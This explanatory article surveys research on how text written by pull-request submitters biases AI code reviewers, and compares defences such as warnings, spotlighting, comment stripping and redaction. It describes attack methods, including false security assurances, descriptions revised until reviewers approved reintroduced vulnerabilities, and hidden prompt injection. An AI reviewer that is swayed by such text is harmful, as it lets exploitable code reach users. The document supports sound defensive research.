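# Defences against biased AI code review: removing, separating and checking what the submitter writes

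## How an AI reviewer reads a pull request, and why the surrounding text changes its verdict

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it goes into use. On platforms such as GitHub, a contributor submits a proposed change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers then accept ("merge") or turn down. AI reviewers, which are systems built on a large language model (LLM), now do some of this work. They read a change and report problems or recommend approval. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report by the company PullFlow that AI reviewers took part in about one in seven pull requests by late 2025.

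Maintainers want a reviewer to notice vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). But an AI reviewer usually reads what the submitter wrote about the code along with the code itself, and that text can change its verdict on the same lines. People disagree about how to prevent this. The easiest proposal to implement is to instruct the reviewer to distrust the text. Redaction withholds some or all of the text. In code-first review, the model analyses the code in a separate step before it sees the text. Claim verification checks each statement about the code against the code itself. Others would make approval depend on a second opinion from another model, a person or a static analyser (a program that examines code by fixed rules without running it).

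### What goes into the reviewer's input

The core of a pull request is the diff, the lines of code that it adds, removes or alters. A pull request also has metadata, which consists of a title, a description (also called the body), a message for each commit (a saved step of the work), the branch name, and the author's identity. The diff itself contains prose too, in the form of code comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The submitter's text is everything the submitter writes that does not execute, namely the metadata and the comments.

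According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot code review combines the code changes, contextual information such as the pull request's title and body, and any custom instructions from the project into a prompt for a model. Qodo's *Local and global metadata injection with multi-stage analysis* lists more inputs for Qodo Merge, a relative of the open-source reviewer PR-Agent. The tool fetches the title, branch name, original description, commit messages, diff and full contents of every modified file. By default, a model then summarises the pull request, and later steps can reuse that summary. A slanted description could therefore reach the final review twice, once directly and once through a summary that looks like the tool's own work.

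CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, collects the title and description to learn the "why" behind a change. CodeRabbit's *The art and science of context engineering for AI code reviews* (2025) puts the average ratio of code to context in the company's prompts at one to one, so about half of what the model reads is something other than the code under review. Much of that context comes from sources other than the title and description. CodeRabbit's *Knowledge Base overview* lists the team's past feedback, coding rules, linked issues and web pages.

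The risk of bias depends on whether the tools keep the submitter's text apart from the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that PR-Agent places the title, branch name and description in the same message as the diff and asks for a verdict in that same call. The programme committee that reviewed their paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy recorded that PR-Agent, CodeRabbit and Copilot code review all put contributor-written metadata into the review prompt without separating it from the code. PR-Agent does warn the model that descriptions and commit messages may be unreliable.

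Some projects use a general-purpose coding agent instead of a dedicated product. With Anthropic's Claude Code, a pull request triggers a workflow that copies the repository onto a temporary machine and starts the agent with the project's own prompt. The agent can search files, read the project's history and look things up on the web. It reads the submitter's text along the way, but it also has more information to check that text against.

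| Part of the input | Who writes it | Does it execute? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the diff | Submitter | Yes |
| Comments in the diff | Submitter | No |
| Title, description, commit messages, branch name | Submitter | No |
| Author name on a commit | Submitter, unless the project enforces signatures | No |
| Review instructions | Maintainers, but see below for Copilot | No |
| Rest of the code base | Earlier contributors | Yes, apart from its comments |

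The author's name on an unsigned commit is only another field that the submitter fills in, and Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier work in which 95.4% of users did not sign. Maintainers should control the review instructions, but according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads its custom instructions from the branch that holds the proposed changes, so that people can try out new instructions before merging them. A submitter can therefore change the guidance for a review by editing those files in the pull request.

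The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the project uses it. By default, a Copilot review does not count towards the approvals a project requires before merging. GitHub lets administrators change this through a feature that was still in public preview, so that Copilot's approval counts as a colleague's would.

### Biasing text and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the input that gives the model instructions, for example to skip a check. Biasing text gives no instructions but influences the model's judgement, for example by praising the author or stressing how routine the change is. In-band bias is the shift in the verdict caused by biasing text that reaches the reviewer through the same input as the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues also distinguish injection, which hijacks the model's instructions, from biasing text, which leaves them in force but skews the model's judgement.

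Sanitisation, which means filtering or normalising the input, can target an injection because it contains a command where no command belongs. Biasing text is harder to sanitise because it can consist of ordinary sentences that honest contributors write every day, some of which may be true. It can also push the verdict either way, through assurances (claims that the code is safe) or alarms (claims that it is unsafe). A malicious submitter has an obvious use for assurances, but alarms also distort a review because they can make the reviewer report problems that are not there.

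### How researchers measure the shift

Most experiments pair code that has a known vulnerability with the same code after the fix. The reviewer flags each sample or lets it pass, and three rates are calculated from these decisions.

- Detection rate (also called recall) = vulnerable samples flagged ÷ all vulnerable samples.
- False positive rate = fixed or safe samples flagged ÷ all fixed or safe samples.
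- Evasion rate = vulnerabilities detected under neutral conditions but missed once the biasing text is present ÷ all vulnerabilities detected under neutral conditions.

Suppose a reviewer flags 80 of 100 vulnerable samples when the surrounding text is neutral. Somebody adds an assurance, and 20 of those 80 now pass. The evasion rate is 20/80, or 25%, which leaves out the 20 samples the reviewer missed from the start. If the assurance also makes the reviewer catch 5 of the samples it first missed, the detection rate falls only from 80% to 65%, but the evasion rate is still 25% because it doesn't offset losses with gains. The evasion rate also includes some noise, because an LLM may answer differently when asked the same thing twice.

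The detection rate minus the false positive rate is a simple measure of whether a reviewer can tell vulnerable code from fixed code. None of the three rates shows this by itself. A reviewer that flags files at random flags vulnerable and fixed code equally often, so the difference is zero whether it flags 5% of the files or 95%.

### When the prompt describes the code as secure

Alexopoulos and colleagues drew 250 pairs of files from CrossVul, a public collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Three of the vulnerable files contained only an error message, which left 247 vulnerable and 250 fixed files in PHP, JavaScript and C. The two versions are hard to tell apart because the median file had 707 lines and the median fix changed five. Six models judged every file under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, two suggested (weakly or strongly) that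 the code was vulnerable, and two suggested (weakly or strongly) that it was not. The task and answer format were the same in all five.

The strong statement that the code was secure had the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files under neutral framing but only 3.6% with this statement. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, went from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The detection rates of the other four models fell by 16 to 60 percentage points. The table gives the detection rates under both framings in per cent and the difference in percentage points. The false positive rates are 100% minus the share of fixed files that each model correctly let pass.

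| Model | Neutral: detection | Neutral: false positives | Difference | "Secure": detection | "Secure": false positives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 96.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 1.6 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 92.8 | 2.7 | 79.4 | 66.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 1.7 | 75.5 | 54.9 | 20.6 |
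| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 7.7 | 88.8 | 71.2 | 17.6 |

The first four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two Claude 4.5 models from autumn 2025. All six are therefore older than the leading models of December 2026. Milder wording had much less effect. A weak suggestion that the code was free of bugs cut detection to 74.1% for GPT-4o-mini and to 14.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but changed detection by less than two percentage points for the other four. Suggestions that a bug was present changed little for most models, which already flagged nearly everything.

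Under neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini, for example, flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the fixed ones, a difference of 0.4 points. Under secure framing it flagged 3.6% and 2.0%, a difference of 1.6 points. The model went from flagging almost every file to flagging almost none, but its ability to tell vulnerable files from fixed ones was close to chance under both framings. The secure framing cannot have destroyed the model's ability to find these vulnerabilities, because it had almost none on this test to begin with.

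Testing only vulnerable files would have missed this. The neutral reviewer would have looked excellent, as would any defence that brought detection back to 97%, and a script that prints "vulnerable" for every input would have scored 100%. A defence must therefore be tested on both vulnerable and fixed code. If it restores detection but raises false alarms by the same amount, it has only moved the reviewer's threshold for flagging code back.

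The two Claude 4.5 models show a less expected pattern. When the prompt called the code secure, they separated vulnerable from fixed files better than before, by 20.6 points instead of 1.7 for Sonnet and by 17.6 instead of 7.7 for Opus. Much of this is probably arithmetic. A reviewer that flags nine files in ten has little room to show a difference, and one that becomes choosier can show more without understanding the code any better. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that is meant to be independent of the threshold. It converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and takes the distance between them. For Opus 4.5 it comes to about 0.54 under neutral framing and 0.66 under secure framing, which is a small change. For Sonnet 4.5 it rises from about 0.23 to 0.57, but the first of these figures rests on fewer than twenty files that the model let pass, and I would not — 

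### Flags that were right, and flags that were right by accident

*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above should end at "let pass"; the words after that are a drafting slip.*

Alexopoulos and colleagues counted any flag on a fixed file as a false positive. They checked 240 of these flags by hand and found that 25% pointed to a real bug, unrelated to the vulnerability under study, that the project later repaired. For Opus 4.5, the best model, the share was 57.5%. The false positive rates above are therefore upper bounds, and the bound for Opus 4.5 is rather loose.

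A model can also flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Under neutral framing, Opus 4.5 identified the actual vulnerability in only 54.0% of its detections, and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%. Under secure framing, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying them by the detection rates shows how often each model found the real flaw across all vulnerable files. Opus found it in about 52% of files under neutral framing and 55% under secure framing, and Sonnet in about 41% and 44%. By this stricter measure, secure framing did not lower the two newer models' performance. It did lower that of GPT-4o-mini, which correctly identified 8 of 247 vulnerabilities under secure framing.

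This experiment also put the framing in the detection prompt itself, where a real submitter cannot write. It shows that the models are susceptible to framing, but not how much a pull request description would change their verdicts.

### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

Shahriar and colleagues tested a wider range of context on eight models released between December 2024 and February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the code fixed and varied its claimed author, the prompt's description of the task or its stakes, and the claimed findings of an earlier security check. Each kind of context came in a reassuring and an alarming version. The samples were 435 pairs of vulnerable and benign C/C++ functions, plus 1,242 vulnerable Java and 970 vulnerable Python snippets.

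Of the 144 differences in detection between the two versions, 133 were statistically significant. Relative to each model's neutral detection rate, the average difference was 33.2% for the framing of the task, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author. Only the framing shifted every model's detection rate in the expected direction. The earlier result had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, which detected fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt said that a scan had marked the code vulnerable. The author's standing seemed to have almost no effect on Sonnet 4.6's average detection rate, but the model missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was senior and another 15 only when the author was junior.

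On the C/C++ pairs, where both rates are available, detection and false positives rose and fell together. A regression over 48 combinations of model and context gave a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073), so for each extra percentage point of detection, the models flagged about one more percentage point of benign code. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how readily a model flags code, not how well it tells flawed code from benign code. Their reading of individual answers is consistent with this. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 switched to the correct verdict after being told that a security expert had written the code, but it named the actual flaw in only two.

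One could object that context is evidence. If junior developers do write more vulnerable code, a sensible reviewer should flag their code more readily, which would also raise both rates. Shahriar and colleagues reply that closer inspection of benign code would find nothing, so the false positive rate should not change. That reply seems to overlook that a reviewer who is unsure about the code may reasonably rely on prior odds. The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these models could barely separate the pairs under any condition, and when a reviewer performs near chance, both rates have to move almost equally. A better reply is that a submitter who wants to deceive writes whatever text makes the reviewer less suspicious, so that submitter's assurances carry no information about the code.

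Susceptibility was greatest where the code was most ambiguous. The author's supposed standing shifted detection by an average of 17.0 points for vulnerabilities that require reasoning about a program's state, such as division by zero, compared with 8.6 points for those with a recognisable surface pattern, such as an out-of-bounds write.

Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review pipeline and put reassuring signals only in the metadata, which is text the submitter controls. With all the signals combined, the evasion rate was 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, 33.1% for GPT-5.2 and 45.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the five open-weight models it ranged from 74.7% to 97.2%. They tested only vulnerable code that the models had already detected, so there is no false positive rate for comparison. Alexopoulos and colleagues got deployed versions of Claude Code and CodeRabbit to approve known vulnerabilities by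 revising the accompanying text in response to the reviewer's feedback. When the text was withheld, the verdicts returned to their baseline.

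## Telling the reviewer to distrust the submitter's text

The simplest defence leaves the submitter's text in the reviewer's input and adds a few sentences telling the reviewer how far to trust it. Maintainers only have to edit a prompt. The reviewer keeps whatever is useful in the description and comments, and each review still takes a single call to the model. The argument for using no other defence is that a capable model already judges code mainly by the code, and that a clear warning removes most of the remaining bias. These two claims need separate evidence, since a model may resist misleading text without any warning, and a warning may do little for a model that is easily misled.

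### Warnings and marks

A general warning is an instruction to base the verdict on the code alone. Shahriar and colleagues tested one that told the model to rely on the code's logic and control flow and let no metadata or comments influence it. Their stronger version named titles, descriptions, commit messages, author names, branch names and code comments, and stated that the submitter had written all of them. It also listed the kinds of claim the model must disregard, such as those about earlier reviews, passed checks, the contributor's reputation and urgency.

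Developers can also mark the untrusted text with delimiters or other markers. Hines and colleagues introduced a family of these techniques, called spotlighting, in 2024. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) explains that the marking is meant to let the model tell untrusted data from instructions. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) states the principle that text in scanned code is data and never an instruction, and describes two tools that apply it. Codex Security applies it to all text in the repository, and needs evidence in the source code before it dismisses a finding. Raptor marks off untrusted input, and if that input persuaded the model to dismiss a finding, Raptor takes the finding up again. Both tools go beyond marking text by restricting what can overturn a finding.

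Marking the submitter's text is better suited to defending against prompt injection than against biasing text. In prompt injection, the model treats data as an instruction, which a clear boundary between the two can prevent. A false assurance can bias the review even if the model correctly identifies it as the submitter's. Shahriar and colleagues' simulated pipeline already put the metadata, description, commit message and diff in separate labelled blocks, and the high evasion rates reported above still occurred. This was only a partial test of spotlighting, because the labels did not describe the text as untrusted.

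### Misleading comments in short programs

Thornton's experiment is the strongest evidence that capable models need little help. Thornton wrote 100 code samples (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known vulnerability. Every sample had a version without comments and versions with accurate, neutral, subtly misleading or adversarial comments. Thornton used the adversarial comments to vouch for the code. The first 30 samples also had three more elaborate deceptive versions. All versions of a sample had the same executable code.

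Eight models, in the versions available in February 2026, produced 9,366 evaluations. The main comparison was between bare code and code with adversarial comments, under an ordinary security prompt without a warning. The table gives detection rates in per cent, and its last two columns show the number of samples whose result changed when the comments were added.

| Model | No comments | Adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
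|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.9 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0 | 93.0 | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1 | 92.0 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 71.0 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0 | 58.0 | 12 | 17 |

No difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.219). The elaborate versions did no better. They seemed at first to raise detection, but the 30 samples that contained them were easier than the rest, and the effect nearly disappeared when Thornton compared the same samples with and without comments.

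Thornton suggests that models have seen many repositories in which comments and code disagree, that they can check a comment against the code, and that they recognise common vulnerability patterns so readily that prose cannot override this. The flaws the models missed were mostly hard to detect for other reasons. Four of the five commercial models overlooked a flaw that leaks a secret through the time a program takes to run, even when the code had no comments.

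The last two columns show that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 missed 12 of the 53 vulnerabilities it had found in bare code, an evasion rate of about 23%, although its detection rate rose. The commercial models' evasion rates range from about 1% for Opus 4.6 to 7% for Sonar Pro. Thornton ran each combination only once, and about as many vulnerabilities went from missed to found as from found to missed, which suggests that chance explains most of these changes.

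The test could also have overlooked a modest effect, though its results rule out a large average effect on these samples. Thornton calculates that five new misses and no new detections would give a p-value of 0.063, so a loss of five percentage points might not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because Thornton counted a vulnerability as detected if the answer contained any of a list of keywords. A comment that denies a flaw may contain one of these keywords, so an answer that only repeats the comment would count as a detection. Thornton found one such case among 14 answers to the elaborate versions. This error would hide misses only in the adversarial condition, because only that condition has such comments to repeat. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because both conditions used the same list, but that would not apply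 to this error.

Thornton also tried two other prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, adversarial comments caused 14 new misses across the five commercial models. That number fell to 4 when the prompt warned the models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code. It fell only to 10 when the prompt prescribed a method (list where data enters, list where it is used, trace the paths between them), perhaps because a fixed procedure draws attention away from flaws that do not fit it. The warning produced the larger drop, but the counts are small. Thornton tested no safe code, so the warning may just have made the models more likely to flag any code.

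### Thornton's four automated defences

Thornton then compared four defences that change the input or the procedure in 4,646 further evaluations with four of the commercial models. The first strips all comments. The second runs the review twice, with and without comments, and keeps every flaw that either run reports. The third runs a static analyser first and asks the model to verify its findings. The fourth scans the comments with about 30 text patterns and adds a warning to the prompt when it finds something suspicious. The table shows detection rates in per cent and, in the last column, how many of 57 earlier misses each defence recovered.

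| Defence | Overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 | |
| Strip comments | 93.2 | 96.9 | 89.0 | 95.9 | 91.0 | 17 |
| Review twice | 96.1 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 97.2 | 95.5 | 20 |
| Static analyser | 96.9 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 27 |
| Flag suspicious comments | 95.1 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 0 |

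Thornton recommends the static analyser as the first choice and advises against stripping comments, but differences of a few points between the defences mean little. Flagging suspicious comments recovered none of the earlier misses, yet overall detection rose from 92.5% to 95.1%. That cannot happen if the trials are the same, so the defences must have been tested on a different mix of samples or comments from the undefended models. Stripping comments should also give the same results as the first experiment, where the models saw code without comments, but GPT-5.2's detection rate rose from 93.0% to 95.9% and Sonar Pro's fell from 96.1% to 91.0%.

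The main evidence against stripping is DeepSeek Chat's fall in detection from 93.0% to 89.0%, which may be due to chance. The model also detected 89.0% on bare code in the first experiment, and its rise to 93.0% with adversarial comments was not significant.

The static analyser had an unusual advantage because Thornton had used such tools to confirm that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the set. It could therefore often point the model to the answer. On real code, it would miss some flaws and raise false alarms. Reviewing twice had a different advantage, because keeping every flaw reported in either review can only add detections. It also adds false positives, which Thornton did not measure.

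The fourth defence also instructs the reviewer, but it adds a warning only when needed. It recovered none of the missed flaws. Thornton says this is because most of the missed flaws in the samples were hard to see in the first place, and a warning about comments doesn't help a model understand code.

### Many comments and very large files

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) tested how comments affect AI review of real malicious code. In March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines of comments to AI reviewers saying the code was harmless. Its researchers added such comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and ran seven unnamed models on them, three "frontier" and four cheaper, in 18,400 calls.

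With 20 comments, one frontier model's detection rate stayed at 67% and the other two models' rates rose by three and five percentage points. Among the cheaper models, one rate fell from 90% to 67%, another fell by five points, and the remaining two rose. With 1,000 comments, all three frontier models flagged more scripts than they did without any, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. Two of them also began to return garbled answers or refusals. If that happened in a project that accepts any change the reviewer doesn't flag, the project would approve code without a review.

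Cloudflare gives more weight to the share of the file that the comments take up. Where they made up less than 1%, average detection was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. Where they made up more than a quarter, it was about 98%. Cloudflare concludes that sparse comments deceive and dense ones give the attacker away. But the size of the file affects both figures. Twenty comments are a tiny part of a huge file and a large part of a small one, and the models rarely caught the huge files even without comments:

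| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Among files of similar size, 20 comments changed detection by between −7.2 and +4.9 points, and the largest drop came from a group of only three scripts. Much of the 14-point gap for sparse comments therefore probably reflects the large files in that group. The bottom row may be more useful for code review. Most of the models missed a few lines of harmful code in several megabytes of ordinary library code, and a warning about comments would not have changed that.

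Cloudflare's tests used whole malicious scripts, and finding one subtle flaw introduced by a pull request is a different task. Cloudflare did not test harmless scripts or warnings to the reviewer. It recommends removing comments before analysis and calls this "highly effective", but reports no test of it.

### Differences between models

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to an actual review. They reversed 150 historical security fixes to reintroduce the vulnerabilities, then submitted every reversed fix as a pull request with 15 kinds of misleading description. The reviewer could read files, search the code base and look at the history before approving or rejecting the change. The prompt asked for a code review and mentioned neither security nor deception, so the results show how well the models resisted misleading descriptions without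 a warning.

Of the 2,250 pull requests, Melo and colleagues kept 1,062 that at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (both released in April 2026) and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every kind of description. Rejection rates for Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast were about 20 percentage points lower on average. Under the most effective descriptions, weaker models rejected fewer than 35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, because every pull request kept had already fooled at least one of them.

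Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted in different ways. Opus 4.7 explicitly described the submission as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, but it used its tools heavily and rejected many changes because the description did not match the code. It still approved some harmful changes whose descriptions included a coherent engineering reason.

The most important factor was whether the reviewer could check the claim. Models often caught descriptions that the diff contradicted, but were more easily misled by appeals to evidence outside the repository. GLM-5 did worst against claims that somebody had already approved the change. When the changes that got past it this way came with other descriptions, it rejected more than 80% of them. It was evidently able to object to the code, but the description changed its conclusion.

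The benchmark supports the view that stronger models need less protection, but it contains no legitimate pull requests, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Rejecting a pull request also doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the danger. For use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 gave a security reason in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. Some of the other answers correctly described the programming error but didn't explain how an attacker could exploit it.

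### When the warning fails

Shahriar and colleagues tested both their warnings in the simulated pipeline, with all the reassuring signals combined. The table gives the evasion rates in per cent.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 27.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7 | 64.3 | 39.0 |
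| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 88.7 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9 | 88.2 | 88.5 |

The stronger warning removed most of the effect for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No open-weight model got below 39%, and Llama 4 hardly changed. Both warnings made evasion more frequent on Sonnet 4.6, which had been the most resistant without a warning. The increase of nearly nine points is well above the average run-to-run standard deviation of 3.3 points in the main experiment. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps the instruction to rely only on the code raised the level of evidence Sonnet required before flagging anything. Testing the same warning on vulnerable code with neutral metadata would help settle this, but they report no such test.

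The good results are uncertain too. On the C/C++ pairs, GPT-5.2 already flagged 90.1% of vulnerable functions and 86.0% of benign ones under neutral conditions. Shahriar and colleagues do not report false positive rates under the warnings, so we can't tell whether the submitter's text misled GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less or whether they just flagged benign code even more often.

The test also favoured the stronger warning, because the claims it listed to disregard closely matched those in the misleading metadata. But the models had to give their verdict first and then an explanation of at most ten words, which left them little room to work through the code as the warning asked. A reviewer that reasons at length might make better use of the warning, but this is uncertain. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found that instructions gave little protection against comments revised in response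 to the reviewer's answers, even when the instructions asked the reviewer to reason step by step from the code first.

Thornton and Shahriar and colleagues both tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a warning, GPT-5.2's evasion rate was about 3% in Thornton's experiment and 33.1% in Shahriar and colleagues', while Gemini's was about 4% and 45.5%. Because the models were the same, the difference must come from the tests. Thornton used short samples with fairly recognisable flaws and put the misleading text in comments. Shahriar and colleagues put it in the metadata and used functions from real C/C++ projects, where the models could barely tell vulnerable code from fixed code. The difference in code probably explains much of the gap, because bias is greatest where code is ambiguous, but neither experiment isolates its effect. If so, Thornton's result would hold for flaws that a good model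 recognises at once, but a malicious submitter has every reason to choose flaws that are harder to recognise.

False assurances still mislead some newer models. The models tested in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) included some released between May and July 2026, such as Qwen3.7-Max. In four of the seven models added for the replication, false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 13 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The assurances were presented as output from a static analyser, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's description, and the seven models ran with reasoning switched off. Liu and Gao did not test warnings on these seven models, and the benefit of the best instruction they found with an older DeepSeek model did not replicate on new code.

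### Why a warned reviewer may still use the claim

A language model produces its answer from everything in its input, including any warning to distrust the submitter's text. The warning makes some continuations less likely, but the submitter's claim remains in the input and can still influence each step of the analysis.

Suppose a pull request removes a safety check, and the description gives a reason why the check was unnecessary. A warned reviewer may begin by stating that it will disregard the description. It then reads the diff, notices the missing check and has to decide whether the removal is dangerous. That depends on code the reviewer hasn't looked at, such as whether another function has already validated the data, but the description has supplied an answer. If the reviewer now writes that the data is already valid, the sentence reads like a finding about the code, although its only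 source is the submitter. If the claim is false, the reviewer can reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong verdict.

This is how a warning could fail, but the experiments above do not establish that it happened in them. The second half of the process does appear in the reviews that Melo and colleagues examined, which included no warning. Reviewers often identified the removed code, repeated the submitter's explanation that something else provided the same protection, and approved the change without looking for that protection. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano did this particularly often.

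A reviewer's claim that it followed the warning, such as "I have ignored the description", is weak evidence that it did. Liu and Gao note, citing earlier research, that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what determined its answer. A better test is to have the model review the same code with and without the submitter's text, under the same warning, and compare the verdicts on both vulnerable and safe samples.

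## Removing the submitter's text before review

Unlike a warning, redaction removes the misleading claim from the reviewer's input. If a program deletes the submitter's text before the model runs, two pull requests with the same code give the model the same input, whatever their submitters wrote. The verdicts can then differ only by the model's ordinary run-to-run variation. This follows from the design, so it holds for any model and doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

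Redaction protects the reviewer only from text that the program actually removes, and it doesn't help a reviewer that reads bare code badly. The programme committee that reviewed Shahriar and colleagues' paper pointed out that their experiments had left out this defence. Shahriar and colleagues replied that it could be useful but would deprive the reviewer of context, such as the purpose of a change. They suggested withholding the description and commit messages only while the model judges security.

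### A redaction pipeline, step by step

The pipeline first removes the title, description, branch name and author identity. A product that assembles one prompt can do this by leaving out those fields. An agent such as Claude Code is harder to isolate because it can read the project's history and may be able to fetch the description from GitHub. Its operator has to remove the tools that allow this, or give the agent a copy of the repository from which it cannot reach the pull request.

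The simplest way to remove the submitter's commit messages is to combine all the commits in the pull request into one, with a fixed message and a placeholder author. The history from before the pull request can stay.

The third step strips the comments. It should use a parser, which breaks code down by the grammar of its language, because a plain text search can mistake other text for comments. In JavaScript, for example, two slashes open a comment but also occur in every web address in the code. The pipeline should strip both the old and new versions of each file before recomputing the diff, because otherwise every old comment would show up as a deletion. If it replaces the comments with blank space, the reviewer's line numbers will still match the real file.

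Some cases need a rule for each language. In Go, certain comments tell the compiler whether to include a file, so they affect the program. Python's documentation strings have the opposite problem: they do a comment's job, but a parser classes them as strings. (Wu and Nita-Rotaru looked at a milder alternative, screening comments instead of deleting them all.)

The fourth step deals with text that people cannot see. Microsoft (2026) found attempts at prompt injection inside HTML comments, which browsers do not display but which remain in the raw text that the model reads. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text could also manipulate coding agents on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's development platform. Dropping the description removes any text hidden there, but documentation files and strings in the code can also contain hidden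 text. A cleaning program can delete HTML comments, hidden attributes and invisible characters. Inside code, flagging an invisible character is safer than deleting it, since deletion could change what the program does and the model would then review something that nobody submitted.

Cleaning of this kind only ensures that the model reads what a person would see. A false assurance in plain view gets through.

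Finally, the pipeline gives the reviewer the stripped diff and trusted repository files, which are the versions on the target branch before the pull request. The review instructions must also come from the target branch, which rules out Copilot's practice of reading them from the submitter's branch. Documentation changes are part of the diff, but they are also prose by the submitter, so a strict pipeline withholds them from the security review.

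### Approvals before and after redaction

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction on 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects. For each one, they prepared a pull request that undid the fix and revised the accompanying text in response to the reviewer's objections. Claude Code reviewed 17 of these pull requests and CodeRabbit 16. The researchers then removed the description, the commit message and the code comments in different combinations. The table shows how many harmful changes each reviewer approved.

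| Text removed | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and comments | 1 | 3 |
| *For comparison: same code, no biasing text* | 1 | 3 |

The four approvals that remained after full redaction were the same four that occurred when the pull requests had no biasing text to begin with. Redaction therefore removed all of the measured bias, and the remaining approvals were due to the reviewers' own failure to see the danger in the code. An earlier version of the study describes one such case, a flaw in a software kit for connecting AI models to tools. Claude Code found no issues under any condition, and the researchers attributed this to the flaw affecting only non-standard configurations.

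The evasion rate leaves out changes that the reviewer approves anyway. For Claude Code, it fell from 16 of 16 to 4 of 16 when the description was removed, and to zero after full redaction. For CodeRabbit, it fell from 12 of 13 to 8 of 13, and then to zero.

Removing only the description did much less for CodeRabbit, preventing four approvals. If no case moved the other way, chance alone would produce a change that large about 13% of the time. The fall from 11 approvals to 3 is much harder to explain by chance.

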